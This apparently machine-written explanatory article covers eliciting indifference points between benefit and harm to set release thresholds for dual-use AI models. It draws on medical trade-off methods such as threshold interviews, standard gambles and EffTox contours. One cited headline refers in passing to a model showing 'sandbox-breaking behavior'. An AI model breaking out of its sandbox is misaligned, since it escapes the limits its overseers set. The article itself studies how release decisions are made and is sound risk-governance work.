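# Eliciting indifference points between benefit and harm to set release thresholds for AI models

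## The release decision and what an indifference point is

An indifference point is a pair of benefit and harm levels at which a person has no preference between releasing an AI model and withholding it. A developer can collect several such points from people whose judgement it trusts and use them to separate the combinations of benefit and harm that justify release from those that do not. It can do this before anyone has measured the model. The method comes from medicine and decision analysis. Statisticians planning early trials of cancer drugs, for example, ask doctors how much extra toxicity they would accept for a given gain in effectiveness. For AI models the method is still a proposal, and no developer is known to have published a release decision made this way.

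### Dual-use models and the ways to release them

The decision is hard when a model has a dual-use capability, one that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Evans, in *Dual-use decision making* (2015), dates policymakers' interest in dual use to 2001, when Australian scientists working on mousepox engineered a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. The work could help control plagues of rodents, but it could also help anyone who wanted to modify a human poxvirus. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), give the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins. Developers can filter sensitive material out of the training data, but this may also weaken the beneficial capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

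Release means giving people outside the developer access to a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For a dual-use model, the choice is mostly between four options.

- **Withholding.** The developer keeps the model to itself.
- **Vetted access.** Only people or organisations that the developer has checked may use the model. Anthropic, on its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, offers that model to approved cyberdefenders and life scientists because it "could be used both for good and for harm".
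- **Public access through an interface.** Anyone may send the model requests, but it stays on servers where the developer can filter them. Anthropic sells the model underlying Mythos 5.2 to the general public as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that pass many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains.
- **Open weights.** The developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can download, run and retrain it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that this step goes in one direction: a developer can open a closed model later, but cannot close an open one.

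A developer may move quickly from one release option to the next. Anthropic first judged its Mythos-class capabilities too disruptive to offer to more than a handful of organisations, but released a public version with safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

How a model is released changes how much harm it does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the harm from AI-assisted attacks by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for public access through an interface and lower for vetted access. It can be higher for open weights, because outsiders can strip the safeguards from their own copy. Using the paper's illustrative numbers for a model about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview, exposure would have to fall to roughly 1.5% of its public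 level before the added harm dropped below $1 billion a year.

Restricting a model also reduces its benefit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable capability elsewhere, so it may delay defenders more than attackers if attackers find substitutes faster. Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor and describes the safeguards as equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Anthropic is right about the robustness, benefit increased and harm did not. The same model therefore has a different pair of benefit and harm levels under each release option.

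### Baseline and uplift

In an invented example, a developer has two candidate models for release, A and B. Without either model, using whatever other tools they have, legitimate users succeed at a beneficial task with probability 0.50, and test novices succeed at a harmless stand-in for a harmful task with probability 0.048. These two figures are the baseline, the benefit and harm to expect if the developer releases neither model. Model A raises them to 0.80 and 0.10, and model B raises them to 0.85 and 0.17.

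Uplift is the change in people's success at a task that access to the model causes, compared with the baseline. Model A has a beneficial uplift of 0.30 and a harmful uplift of 0.052; model B has 0.35 and 0.122. Evaluators can show that the model caused the change by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents inconsistent uses of the term. The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance, while the UK AI Safety Institute has tied it to help with harmful tasks and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. Here it covers both beneficial and harmful tasks.

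The choice of baseline is open to dispute. Koessler and colleagues ask whether it should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the developer's own systems or only its competitors'. They also warn that including systems competitors have yet to release might lead each developer to behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

Updating the baseline with every release creates a different problem, because increases that look acceptable one at a time can compound. If the invented developer released model A and then judged model B against it, harm would seem to rise from 0.10 to 0.17. The two releases together would have raised it from 0.048 to 0.17, about three and a half times the original level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect in successive open-weight releases.

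### Odds and odds ratios

Test results are usually given as probabilities, but some methods for setting thresholds use odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.50 gives odds of 1, and 0.80 gives odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. An odds ratio is one odds divided by another, so readers need to know which two are being compared to interpret it. The ratios below divide the odds with each model by the baseline odds for the same task.

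| | Benefit: probability | Benefit: odds | Benefit: odds ratio to baseline | Harm: probability | Harm: odds | Harm: odds ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 1.0 |
| Model A | 0.80 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 0.111 | 2.2 |
| Model B | 0.85 | 5.67 | 5.7 | 0.17 | 0.205 | 4.1 |

For rare events, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities. Model A, for example, multiplies the novices' probability of success by 2.1 and their odds by 2.2. The two ratios differ more for common events. Model A multiplies the legitimate users' probability of success by only 1.6, but their odds by 4.

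An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the event was to begin with. A rise from 0.00048 to about 0.00106 has the same odds ratio as the rise from 0.048 to 0.10, but the uplift is about 90 times smaller. Koessler and colleagues want developers to express increases in risk in absolute terms for much the same reason. Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise would mean many more deaths from heart attacks than from sharks.

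### The formal definition

Write b for a level of benefit and h for a level of harm, and (b₀, h₀) for the baseline, which in the example is (0.50, 0.048). Let V(b, h) be a function that represents one person's preferences, with a higher value for a pair that the person likes better. A pair (b, h) is an indifference point for that person if

V(b, h) = V(b₀, h₀).

In words, the person judges the pair exactly as good as withholding the model.

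Indifference points exist only under certain assumptions. The person must be able to compare the options, and do so consistently. More benefit must be better, and more harm worse, when the other stays the same. V must not jump when benefit or harm changes slightly.

To see how these assumptions produce a point, fix harm at 0.10 and vary the benefit. At a benefit of 0.50 the person prefers to withhold, because the novices do better and the legitimate users gain nothing. Suppose that at 0.95 the same person would release. Since V rises without jumps in between, there must be a level at which the two options are equally good, and since more benefit is always better there can be only one. Say that it lies at 0.70. Then (0.70, 0.10) is an indifference point. (Someone who would refuse even at a benefit of 1 has no such point at that level of harm.)

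These assumptions can be disputed. Koessler and colleagues wonder whether anyone can weigh the benefits of scientific advances against the harms of discrimination or disinformation, and so whether the options can be compared at all. NTIA, a US government agency, observes in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits* that some people may count as harms what others count as benefits, so the two axes would need different labels for them. The invented example avoids most of these problems by using two narrow tasks, one that nearly everybody would call useful and one that nearly everybody would call dangerous.

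The set of indifference points has to pass through the baseline, because V(b₀, h₀) equals itself. This rules out many lines that a committee might otherwise draw. If the committee put the indifference point for a benefit of 0.50 at a harm of 0.06, it would be treating a model that helps only the novices as no worse than no model, which contradicts the assumption that more harm is worse. If it put the point at a harm of 0.03, the developer would turn down some models that help legitimate users without helping the novices. A person might object that releasing even a useless model has a downside, perhaps because open weights are irreversible. That is a fair objection, but it means that benefit and harm as measured here leave out something the person cares about.

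### The exchange rate

Put harm on the horizontal axis and benefit on the vertical one. The indifference points then form a rising curve through the baseline, and the slope of the curve is the exchange rate: the extra benefit that the person requires in return for one more unit of harm. If V is smooth, a small step along the curve leaves it unchanged, so

(∂V/∂b) db + (∂V/∂h) dh = 0, and therefore db/dh = −(∂V/∂h) / (∂V/∂b).

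More harm lowers V and more benefit raises it, so the slope is positive. It is steep for a person who minds extra harm much more than they value extra benefit.

Between the baseline and the point (0.70, 0.10), the person requires 0.20 more benefit to accept 0.052 more harm. On average, they want about 3.8 extra percentage points of success among the legitimate users for each extra point among the novices. Model A has a harm level of 0.10 and a benefit of 0.80, which is above the 0.70 required, so this person would rather release it than withhold it.

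The decision on model B is less clear. At a constant exchange rate, its harm of 0.17 would require a benefit of about 0.97, but its benefit is only 0.85. However, a single point besides the baseline is not enough to tell whether the rate is constant. If the rate falls as harm grows, the same person could accept model B.

Maritime regulators have used a figure of this kind. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators drew on aviation to derive a target ratio for how much societal benefit is needed to outweigh the risk of a single fatality. They estimated benefit from company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because many of its benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never show up in revenue.

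### Forecasts, capability thresholds and risk limits

An indifference point expresses what a person values. It is easy to confuse with a forecast of harm, which is a belief about the world. For example, Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better data could show that estimate to be wrong, but even with an accurate estimate, people would still have to judge how much benefit would make up for another billion dollars of damage. Two people can agree that model A would raise the novices' success to 0.10 and still disagree about releasing it.

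A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards or restrictions, regardless of the model's benefits. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Anterola and colleagues quote, a model can reach the "High" level in cybersecurity by removing bottlenecks to cyber operations through end-to-end automation against reasonably hardened targets. This criterion depends only on the model's capacity for harm, so two models with equal hacking ability are treated the same, even if one is far more useful to defenders.

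A maximum acceptable risk is a limit that does not change with the benefit. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The limit is no looser for a faster or cheaper aircraft. Regulators may well consider benefits when they choose the number, but the people who apply it do not weigh benefits against risk. If a developer adopted such a cap for its models, the cap would be a fixed harm limit, a level of harm that no amount of benefit may offset.

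Beliefs and values are harder to separate when people answer questions. Evans quotes a formula from the ethicists Miller and Selgelid in which the danger of a piece of research is the probability of a bad outcome (a belief) multiplied by its disvalue (a value). But h in the invented example is only the novices' success at a stand-in task. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success. The novices' test informs only the probability of success, so a person who gives an indifference point has to supply the number of attempts and the harm per success from their own beliefs.

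Suppose two people consider a successful attack equally bad, but one expects 10 attempts a year and the other 100. If the test predicts real attacks perfectly, the first person will expect model A's harmful uplift of 0.052 to cause about half an extra successful attack a year, and the second will expect about five. The second person will demand a much higher exchange rate, which will look like a difference in values even though they disagree only about the number of attempts. Anyone who wants to learn people's values from their indifference points has to give everyone the same figures beforehand for the number of attempts and the damage per success.

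## How indifference points are elicited

Once everyone on a panel has the same figures for the number of attempts and the damage per success, an interviewer can ask about their values. The interviewer can ask each person directly for an indifference point, or offer a series of choices and note where the person switches from release to withholding. Medical researchers use both methods, along with more elaborate ones based on gambles and weights. The choice of method can change the indifference point a person gives, sometimes by enough to reverse a decision.

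### Direct matching

In direct matching, the interviewer describes one option in full and another with a number missing, and the person fills in the number that makes the two equally good. For the invented example, the interviewer might ask: "Without the model, legitimate users succeed with probability 0.50 and novices with probability 0.048. With it, legitimate users would succeed with probability 0.70. How often would novices have to succeed for release to be exactly as good as withholding?" This is the quickest method because a single answer gives an indifference point.

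Thall, Cook and Estey (2006), in *Adaptive Dose Selection Using Efficacy-Toxicity Trade-Offs*, plan cancer trials using three pairs of efficacy and toxicity probabilities that a physician considers equally good. The physician first chooses a pair in which neither probability is 0 or 1. The physician then supposes that toxicity is impossible and gives the lowest efficacy that would be as good as the first pair. Finally, the physician supposes that efficacy is certain and gives the highest toxicity that would be as good. In a trial for relapsed leukaemia, the three pairs, with efficacy first, were (0.60, 0.40), (0.20, 0) and (1, 0.50). A caption in the paper gives the last toxicity as 0.40, but this must be a slip, because the physician would then see no advantage in raising efficacy from 60% to 100% at the same toxicity. Software plots the points and a curve through them during the interview,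 so the physician can see the result and change the numbers.

These three pairs only have to be equally good, but for a release decision, each also has to be exactly as good as withholding the model.

### Repeated choices

Few people have a ready answer to a matching question, and most probably find it easier to choose between two options. An interviewer can use such choices to narrow down the indifference point by bisection. The interviewer finds one level of harm that the person accepts and one that they reject, offers a level about halfway between, and repeats the process with the narrower range. The table shows an example in which an invented developer answers questions about a model with a benefit of 0.70.

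| Harm offered | Answer | Where the indifference point lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Release | Above 0.10 |
| 0.20 | Withhold | Between 0.10 and 0.20 |
| 0.15 | Withhold | Between 0.10 and 0.15 |
| 0.12 | Cannot choose | At or near 0.12 |

The last answer could mean that the developer finds the options equally good or that they don't know which is better. To find out, the interviewer can lower the harm slightly, from 0.12 to 0.11. A developer who was indifferent should now choose release. If the developer still can't choose, they have no settled preference across a range of harm levels, and the interviewer should record that range.

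The clear answers alone place the point between 0.10 and 0.15. *Using the Threshold Technique to Elicit Patient Preferences* (Hauber and Coulter, 2019) explains that researchers can report this interval as it is, take its midpoint (here 0.125), or estimate an average across many people with a regression for interval data. If this developer does choose release at 0.11, the interviewer can record (0.70, 0.12) as an indifference point.

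Each choice halves the interval containing the indifference point. Starting from the full range of 0.048 to 1, an interviewer needs seven choices to locate the point to within 0.01, whereas matching takes one question.

The interviewer then looks for two end points, as Thall and colleagues do. The developer is indifferent at a benefit of 0.40 when harm is fixed at 0, and at a harm of 0.20 when benefit is fixed at 1. The first point, (0.40, 0), is odd to imagine because legitimate users would do worse than without the model and novices would never succeed. This point means the developer would give up 0.10 of benefit to eliminate the existing 0.048 of harm.

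Given these answers, the developer must prefer to release model A, which at (0.80, 0.10) has more benefit and less harm than (0.70, 0.12). Model B, at (0.85, 0.17), has more of both than (0.70, 0.12) and less of both than (1, 0.20), so the developer needs a curve between those two points to judge it.

### The threshold technique with patients

Medical researchers call their version of repeated choices the threshold technique. A patient or physician compares a reference option, often the standard treatment, with a target option that has an extra benefit and an extra burden. The researcher then makes one feature of the target more attractive if they chose the reference, or less attractive if they chose the target, and asks again. The threshold is the level of that feature at which the person is indifferent between the two options. Hauber and Coulter reviewed 43 of these studies, published between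 1991 and 2016. Of these, 28 measured the minimum benefit people required and 14 measured the maximum risk they accepted.

Devereaux and colleagues (2001) asked the same people both questions about treating atrial fibrillation, a heart condition that can cause strokes. Warfarin and aspirin reduce the risk of a stroke but increase the risk of severe bleeding. The researchers told patients and physicians that without treatment the two-year risks were 12% for stroke and 3% for severe bleeding. They then fixed one side of the trade-off and varied the other. The results below are averages in percentage points.

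| Drug and fixed change in risk | Threshold sought | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, bleeding up 2 points | Smallest acceptable fall in stroke risk | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Aspirin, bleeding up 0.3 points | Smallest acceptable fall in stroke risk | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Warfarin, stroke down 8 points | Largest acceptable rise in bleeding risk | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Aspirin, stroke down 3 points | Largest acceptable rise in bleeding risk | 14.7 | 6.7 |

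The physicians minded bleeding more than the patients did. Individuals also varied widely. The patients' answers in the third row had a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

The averages imply different exchange rates depending on which side the researchers varied. In the first row, patients wanted 0.9 points less stroke risk for each extra point of bleeding risk (1.8 divided by 2). In the third row, for the same drug, they wanted only about 0.46 (8 divided by 17.4). Dividing averages is crude, but the rates differ by a factor of two. One likely reason is that the researchers had also described the cost and inconvenience of treatment. Patients would then want some of the benefit to make up for burdens such as clinic visits, and that part is a larger share of the total when the extra bleeding risk is small. The exchange rate itself may also fall as bleeding risk rises. Or the starting offer in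 the third exercise, a bleeding risk of 25%, may have led patients to give higher answers.

Interviews about AI models would have the same ambiguity. If a developer thinks that any release has a fixed drawback, such as the loss of control over open weights, they will seem to require a large benefit in exchange for the first small unit of harm.

### The standard gamble

All of these questions treat the levels of benefit and harm as known, but a developer knows them only roughly, and two people with the same indifference points may react differently to that uncertainty. The standard gamble measures this reaction. In its medical form, a person chooses between staying in a given state of health for life and taking a gamble that ends in either full health or immediate death. *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis* describes how the researcher changes the chance of death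 until the person is indifferent. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, a person who is indifferent at an 80% chance of full health gives the given state a utility of 0.80.

Hall, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty*, propose milder gambles for choosing doses in cancer trials. They would ask a clinician what efficacy, if guaranteed, would be as good as a 50-50 lottery between a treatment with 40% efficacy and one with 60%. If the answer is x, then

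0.5 u(0.40) + 0.5 u(0.60) = u(x),

where u is the clinician's utility. A person who dislikes risk will name a figure below 50%. Hall and colleagues assume that above the efficacy of standard care, say 40%, utility grows in proportion to (x − 0.40)^α. A clinician who answers 48% then satisfies 0.5 × 0.20^α = 0.08^α, which gives α = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, or about 0.76. A clinician with no aversion to risk would answer 50%, which gives α = 1.

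The procedure takes at least 11 answers. The clinician gives a reference level for efficacy and another for toxicity, answers three lottery questions about each, names two equivalences between pairs of efficacy and toxicity levels, and gives one point at the limit of acceptability. Hall and colleagues tested the resulting trial design by simulating a fictitious trial. Such simulations can show that the design finds good doses, but not that clinicians answer the lottery questions reliably. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* criticises the standard gamble as time-consuming, mentally demanding and liable to bias.

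### Swing weighting and discrete choice experiments

In swing weighting, the interviewer describes a case in which every feature is at its worst level, and the person picks the feature they would most like to move to its best level. That change, called a swing, gets 100 points, and the person scores the other swings relative to it. With only benefit and harm to consider, this takes a minute or two.

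An interviewer can use swing weights to check other answers. Suppose the developer gives 100 points to cutting harm from 0.20 to 0.048 and 80 points to raising benefit from 0.50 to 1. If value rises evenly along each scale, every 0.01 of harm is worth 6.6 points and every 0.01 of benefit 1.6 points, so the exchange rate is about 4.1. These weights contradict the earlier interview, in which the developer judged (1, 0.20) to be as good as the baseline of (0.50, 0.048). That judgment implies that the gain in benefit exactly made up for the extra harm, so both swings should have received 100 points.

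The check assumes that a model's value is the value of its benefit plus the (negative) value of its harm, with no interaction between them. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026), researchers interviewed 11 stakeholders in a planning problem individually, elicited swing weights, and tested whether the stakeholders accepted the conditions for adding values. Researchers can also combine swings with repeated choices. In *Patient-centered benefit-risk analysis of transcatheter aortic valve replacement*, patients chose between a less invasive heart procedure and an improvement in some other feature, with three rounds of choices for each pair.

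In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ in several features at once, and the researcher infers the weights from the choices of the whole sample. A simple model for release decisions would be

P(release) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_b Δb − β_h Δh))),

where Δb and Δh are the changes in benefit and harm from the baseline. The two options are equally likely choices when β_b Δb = β_h Δh, so the exchange rate is β_h/β_b. Estimates of 35 for β_h and 10 for β_b, for example, would give a rate of 3.5.

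Hauber and Coulter point out that such an experiment yields a result for the sample rather than a threshold for each respondent. It therefore suits large surveys better than a dozen biosecurity experts. Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023), for example, recruited 459 people with diabetes for *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*. *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies*, a study plan for a rare disease, includes a small minimum sample among its criteria for choosing between nine methods. A developer with few suitable experts has the same reason to favour matching or repeated choices.

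The two methods can also give different results. In *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, patients with lung cancer did both tasks, and the weights and rankings of treatment features differed significantly between them. The paper suggests that people who score swings freely may spread their points too evenly and undervalue what matters most to them. If that happened in a release study, the weights for benefit and harm would be too close together, and whichever mattered more to people would get too little weight.

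### Do matching and choice agree?

If people had fixed indifference points, every method would find the same ones. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) tested this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* with a problem about road safety in Israel, where traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year. One programme would reduce deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. Of 96 people who chose between the programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives.

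Another 146 people saw the problem with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who answered $40 million for the first programme, for instance, must prefer the second when the first costs $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching group preferred the programme that saved more lives.

Psychologists call this the prominence effect. The feature people consider most important, here the number of deaths, counts for more when they choose than when they match. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* extends the finding to other tasks. People's judgments of how strongly they preferred an option resembled choices, the amounts of money they named as equivalent resembled matching, and their ratings on a scale fell in between.

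Experts show the prominence effect too. In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022), participants matched treatments that differed in health risk and cost, then chose between the treatments they had declared equally good. Someone who is indifferent should pick each about equally often. Members of the Swedish public picked the treatment with the lower health risk in 92% of choices, and international experts on health priorities picked it in 84%.

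For release decisions, the direction of the effect depends on which feature people find more important. If it is harm, as seems likely for a task related to weapons, matched indifference points will permit more harm than the same people would accept in a choice. If a developer set its threshold by matching, its own staff could then object to models that pass. Bisection should reduce the problem because it relies on choices, but perhaps not completely, since a person who notices that the offers are closing in on a number may start to think about the number instead of the choice.

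Preferences can also reverse when people set prices instead of choosing. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize, and having to express harm in dollars could affect a developer in a similar way.

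### Scope, starting points and time

People may also give too little weight to quantities. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2002) cites a survey in which separate groups said how much their households would pay to save migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The respondents seem to have based their answers on the image of a drowning bird rather than the number of birds.

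A panel could make the same mistake with a harmful task, by reacting to the idea of a chemical attack and ignoring how many attacks to expect. An interviewer can test for this by splitting the panel at random and telling one half to assume 10 attempts a year and the other 100. If panellists care about the expected number of successful attacks in proportion, the second half should demand about ten times as much benefit for each unit of harm. If both halves give nearly the same exchange rate, the answers are not sensitive to scope, and the developer can't use them to say how much benefit would offset a given amount of damage. (This works only with a fairly large panel, because people's values will differ between the halves anyway.)

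The probability an interview starts with can influence the indifference point it produces. Percy and Llewellyn-Thomas (1995), whose study Hauber and Coulter describe, asked people to choose between an order to resuscitate them and an order not to. For one group, the researchers started with certain survival without brain damage and lowered its probability step by step. For the other, they started with certain brain death and raised the chance of a good outcome. The first group began to refuse resuscitation at a significantly higher chance of a good outcome than the second group needed to accept it.

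Four other studies in the review found no statistically significant effect of starting points. But in one of them, osteoarthritis patients who started with higher risks accepted somewhat larger increases in risk, and a small sample can easily miss an effect of that size. Hauber and Coulter think hypothetical decisions may be more vulnerable to starting-point effects than real ones, because in a real decision the person's actual situation provides a natural starting point. This concern would apply strongly to interviews about an AI model that nobody has built yet, since those decisions are extremely hypothetical.

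Five threshold studies came back to the same people later, with mixed results:

- Percy and Llewellyn-Thomas found a significant association between answers given one week apart. That shows that people kept roughly their rank order, but they could all have moved in the same direction.
- Kennedy and colleagues (2008) asked people about treatment for Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, again after two to four weeks. Reliability was fair to good, and the average change was less than 5% of the largest possible change.
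- Brundage and colleagues (1997) returned after about six weeks to questions about treating lung cancer. This time 85% of the thresholds were lower than before.
- Simes and Coates (2001) repeated their questions to women with breast cancer after three to six months. The extra survival time that the women required had not changed significantly, but the increase that they required in the probability of surviving five years had grown.
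- Duric and colleagues (2005), also studying breast cancer, waited 17 months on average. They found moderate to good agreement and no significant difference.

Hauber and Coulter think these results suggest that preferences become less stable as the interval grows. Five studies are too few to establish that, and the largest shift came after six weeks, while answers stayed fairly stable over 17 months. The shift that Brundage and colleagues found is the most worrying result for a developer. Random changes tend to cancel out across a panel, but if nearly everyone moves the same way, the threshold depends on the week of the interviews.

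### A protocol for release decisions

No published study appears to have asked AI developers or domain experts for indifference points between benefit and harm. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), members of the public rated the risks of using AI to resolve legal conflicts and explained why they would or would not accept them. They rated severity at 3.02 on average on a five-point scale, but that rating does not measure how much benefit would make up for the risk. Anterola and colleagues compare a model's expected harm with a fixed sum and conclude that, for the most advanced models of June 2026, only internal use fell clearly within that limit. They do not ask anyone what benefit would justify exceeding it.

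The protocol below therefore borrows its steps from the medical studies, and nobody has tested it on a decision to release a model.

1. **Fix the tasks and the people.** The panel needs to know exactly who the legitimate users and the novices are, what they are trying to do and how long they have. Thall and colleagues want physicians and statisticians to define efficacy and toxicity together for each trial, because an infection rate that is unremarkable in leukaemia would be unacceptable in lung cancer. In *Different diseases, different needs*, a study of gene therapy, the researchers held focus groups beforehand to learn what patients consider when they make the choice.

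2. **Show the baseline.** People's answers can depend on it. The women whom Simes and Coates interviewed required a smaller gain in survival time when they assumed that they would live 15 years without chemotherapy than when they assumed 5. Other studies found no such dependence, but a developer can't count on that. When rival models or new tools shift the baseline, the developer should ask again.

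3. **Train the participants.** They can practise on an unrelated trade-off and see each probability as a count, such as 48 novices in 1,000. The questions should also be at the right level of detail. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a survey of experts on AI risk that took three attempts to design. The first version asked for an estimate of every variable, which took too long. The second asked for one overall judgement, which gave people too much to consider at once. The third took a middle course, and nobody complained.

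4. **Interview people privately.** If panellists hear a senior colleague's number first, it may act as an anchor. The interviewer starts half of the panel from a low level of harm and half from a high one, and asks everyone for at least one point by matching as well as by choices. How to combine the answers is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.

5. **Feed back the implied trade-offs.** The invented developer's points imply an exchange rate of about 2.1 between (0.40, 0) and the baseline, 2.8 between the baseline and (0.70, 0.12), and 3.8 from there to (1, 0.20). In other words, the developer demands more benefit per unit of harm as harm grows, and should say whether that was the intention. The interviewer then offers a direct choice between two of the points, such as (0.70, 0.12) and (1, 0.20). A clear preference for either one means that at least one of the points is wrong.

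6. **Repeat the interview a few weeks later.** The second session starts from the opposite end of the scale, without showing people their earlier answers. If the points move far enough to change a decision, the developer should treat the models in between as undecided.

Each participant would spend perhaps two hours in total, which is modest. Finding three indifference points at about four choices each would take 12 choices per session, or 24 over two sessions. Each choice would take a minute or two, and training and feedback would take up the rest of the time.

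There is less evidence for the remedies than for the problems. Feedback exposes mistakes, but it doesn't always show how to correct them. Hall and colleagues describe a clinical team planning a trial in myeloma, a blood cancer. The team chose three points it considered equally desirable, which were used to produce a curve of supposedly equal options. When the team compared two points on that curve, it strongly preferred the one with higher efficacy. A second method, which scored the four possible outcomes for a patient, produced curves on which the team strongly preferred the less toxic side. Hall and colleagues think the team's original answers may have been reasonable and that the problem arose when the formulas extended them to the rest of the graph.

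Varying the starting point reveals its influence, but averaging the two groups' answers removes that influence only if the two starting points shift answers by equal amounts in opposite directions. Higher stakes don't seem to reduce reversals much. The economists Grether and Plott (1979) repeated the betting experiments with real money, expecting the reversals to disappear, but the reversals persisted. Hauber and Coulter know of no evidence that the threshold technique is more or less prone to bias than other methods that use hypothetical questions.

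A developer can at least measure how much the results differ between methods. Suppose that at a benefit of 0.70, the panel's choices put the indifference point at a harm of 0.12 and its matching answers put it at 0.14. A model with that benefit passes under both methods if its harm is 0.11 and fails under both if its harm is 0.15. At a harm of 0.13, it fails under choice but passes under matching, so the panel should discuss that model directly.

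## Equivalence contours

The hypothetical developer has named three indifference points, written as (benefit, harm): (0.40, 0), (0.70, 0.12) and (1, 0.20). The baseline, (0.50, 0.048), is a fourth by definition. These points are enough to decide on model A but not on model B, which falls between two of them. For model B, the developer needs an equivalence contour, a curve through pairs of benefit and harm that a person considers equally good. Cancer researchers have an established method for drawing such curves, but it needs several changes before a developer can use it for AI models.

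### The EffTox design

*Dose-Finding Based on Efficacy–Toxicity Trade-Offs* (Thall and Cook, 2004) presents the method, called EffTox, for early trials that search for a good dose of a new drug. In both of the paper's example trials, patients join in groups of three. After each group, the statisticians update their estimates of efficacy and toxicity at every dose, and the next group gets the most desirable dose. To define "desirable", a physician names three equally good pairs of efficacy and toxicity, in the kind of interview described earlier, and the statisticians fit a curve through them. They then fill the rest of the graph with similar curves, and a dose ranks higher the closer its curve is to the ideal of guaranteed efficacy and no toxicity.

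The curves replaced a simpler method in which the physician set only a minimum efficacy and a maximum toxicity, and the trial favoured the dose most likely to exceed the minimum. Efficacy far above the minimum did little to improve a dose's ranking. Thall and Cook simulated a stroke trial in which toxicity never exceeded 5% and efficacy rose from 5% at the lowest dose to 80% at the highest. The older method picked the highest dose in 9% of the simulated trials, while the trade-off method, using the same statistical model, picked it in 74%. A developer that checked only for a minimum benefit and a maximum harm would similarly treat a barely useful model and a very useful one alike.

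### The formula

The formula in use today came two years later. The 2004 curve was inflexible, could miss the physician's points slightly and gave no simple score for a dose, so Cook (2006), in *Efficacy-Toxicity trade-offs based on Lp norms*, replaced it. In the notation used here, the score of a pair (b, h) is

value = 1 − [((1 − b)/(1 − b₁))^p + (h/h₂)^p]^(1/p).

The curve runs from (b₁, 0), the lowest acceptable benefit if harm were impossible, to (1, h₂), the highest acceptable harm if benefit were certain. The first fraction in the formula is the model's shortfall from certain benefit, as a share of the largest shortfall the person would accept. The second is the harm as a share of the largest harm the person would accept. The formula combines them into a distance from the ideal point (1, 0). The ideal point scores 1, pairs on the contour through the person's answers score 0, and pairs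 worse than those on the contour have negative scores.

The third answer, (b₃, h₃), determines p. Write x for (1 − b₃)/(1 − b₁) and y for h₃/h₂. The contour passes through the third point if

x^p + y^p = 1.

If the third point lies strictly between the end points on both scales, x and y are between 0 and 1. The sum then falls steadily from 2 at p = 0 towards 0 as p grows, so it equals 1 at exactly one value of p. The curve can therefore fit any three such answers exactly. Brock (2019) uses the same formula in the open-source software package *trialr* and calls the three answers hinge points.

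The value of p determines how the exchange rate changes along the curve. Differentiating the contour gives

db/dh = ((1 − b₁)/h₂) × [(h/h₂) / ((1 − b)/(1 − b₁))]^(p − 1).

If p = 1, the last factor disappears, the contour is a straight line, and the exchange rate is constant. If p is above 1, the person demands more benefit for each unit of harm as harm grows. At p = 2 the contour is part of an ellipse, and for very large p it approaches the corner of a rectangle. If p is below 1, the exchange rate falls as harm grows. The table keeps the invented developer's end points, (0.40, 0) and (1, 0.20), and varies only p.

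| p | Exchange rate as harm grows | Highest acceptable harm at benefit 0.50 | Highest acceptable harm at benefit 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| 1 | Constant | 0.033 | 0.150 |
| 1.16 | Rises slowly | 0.048 | 0.165 |
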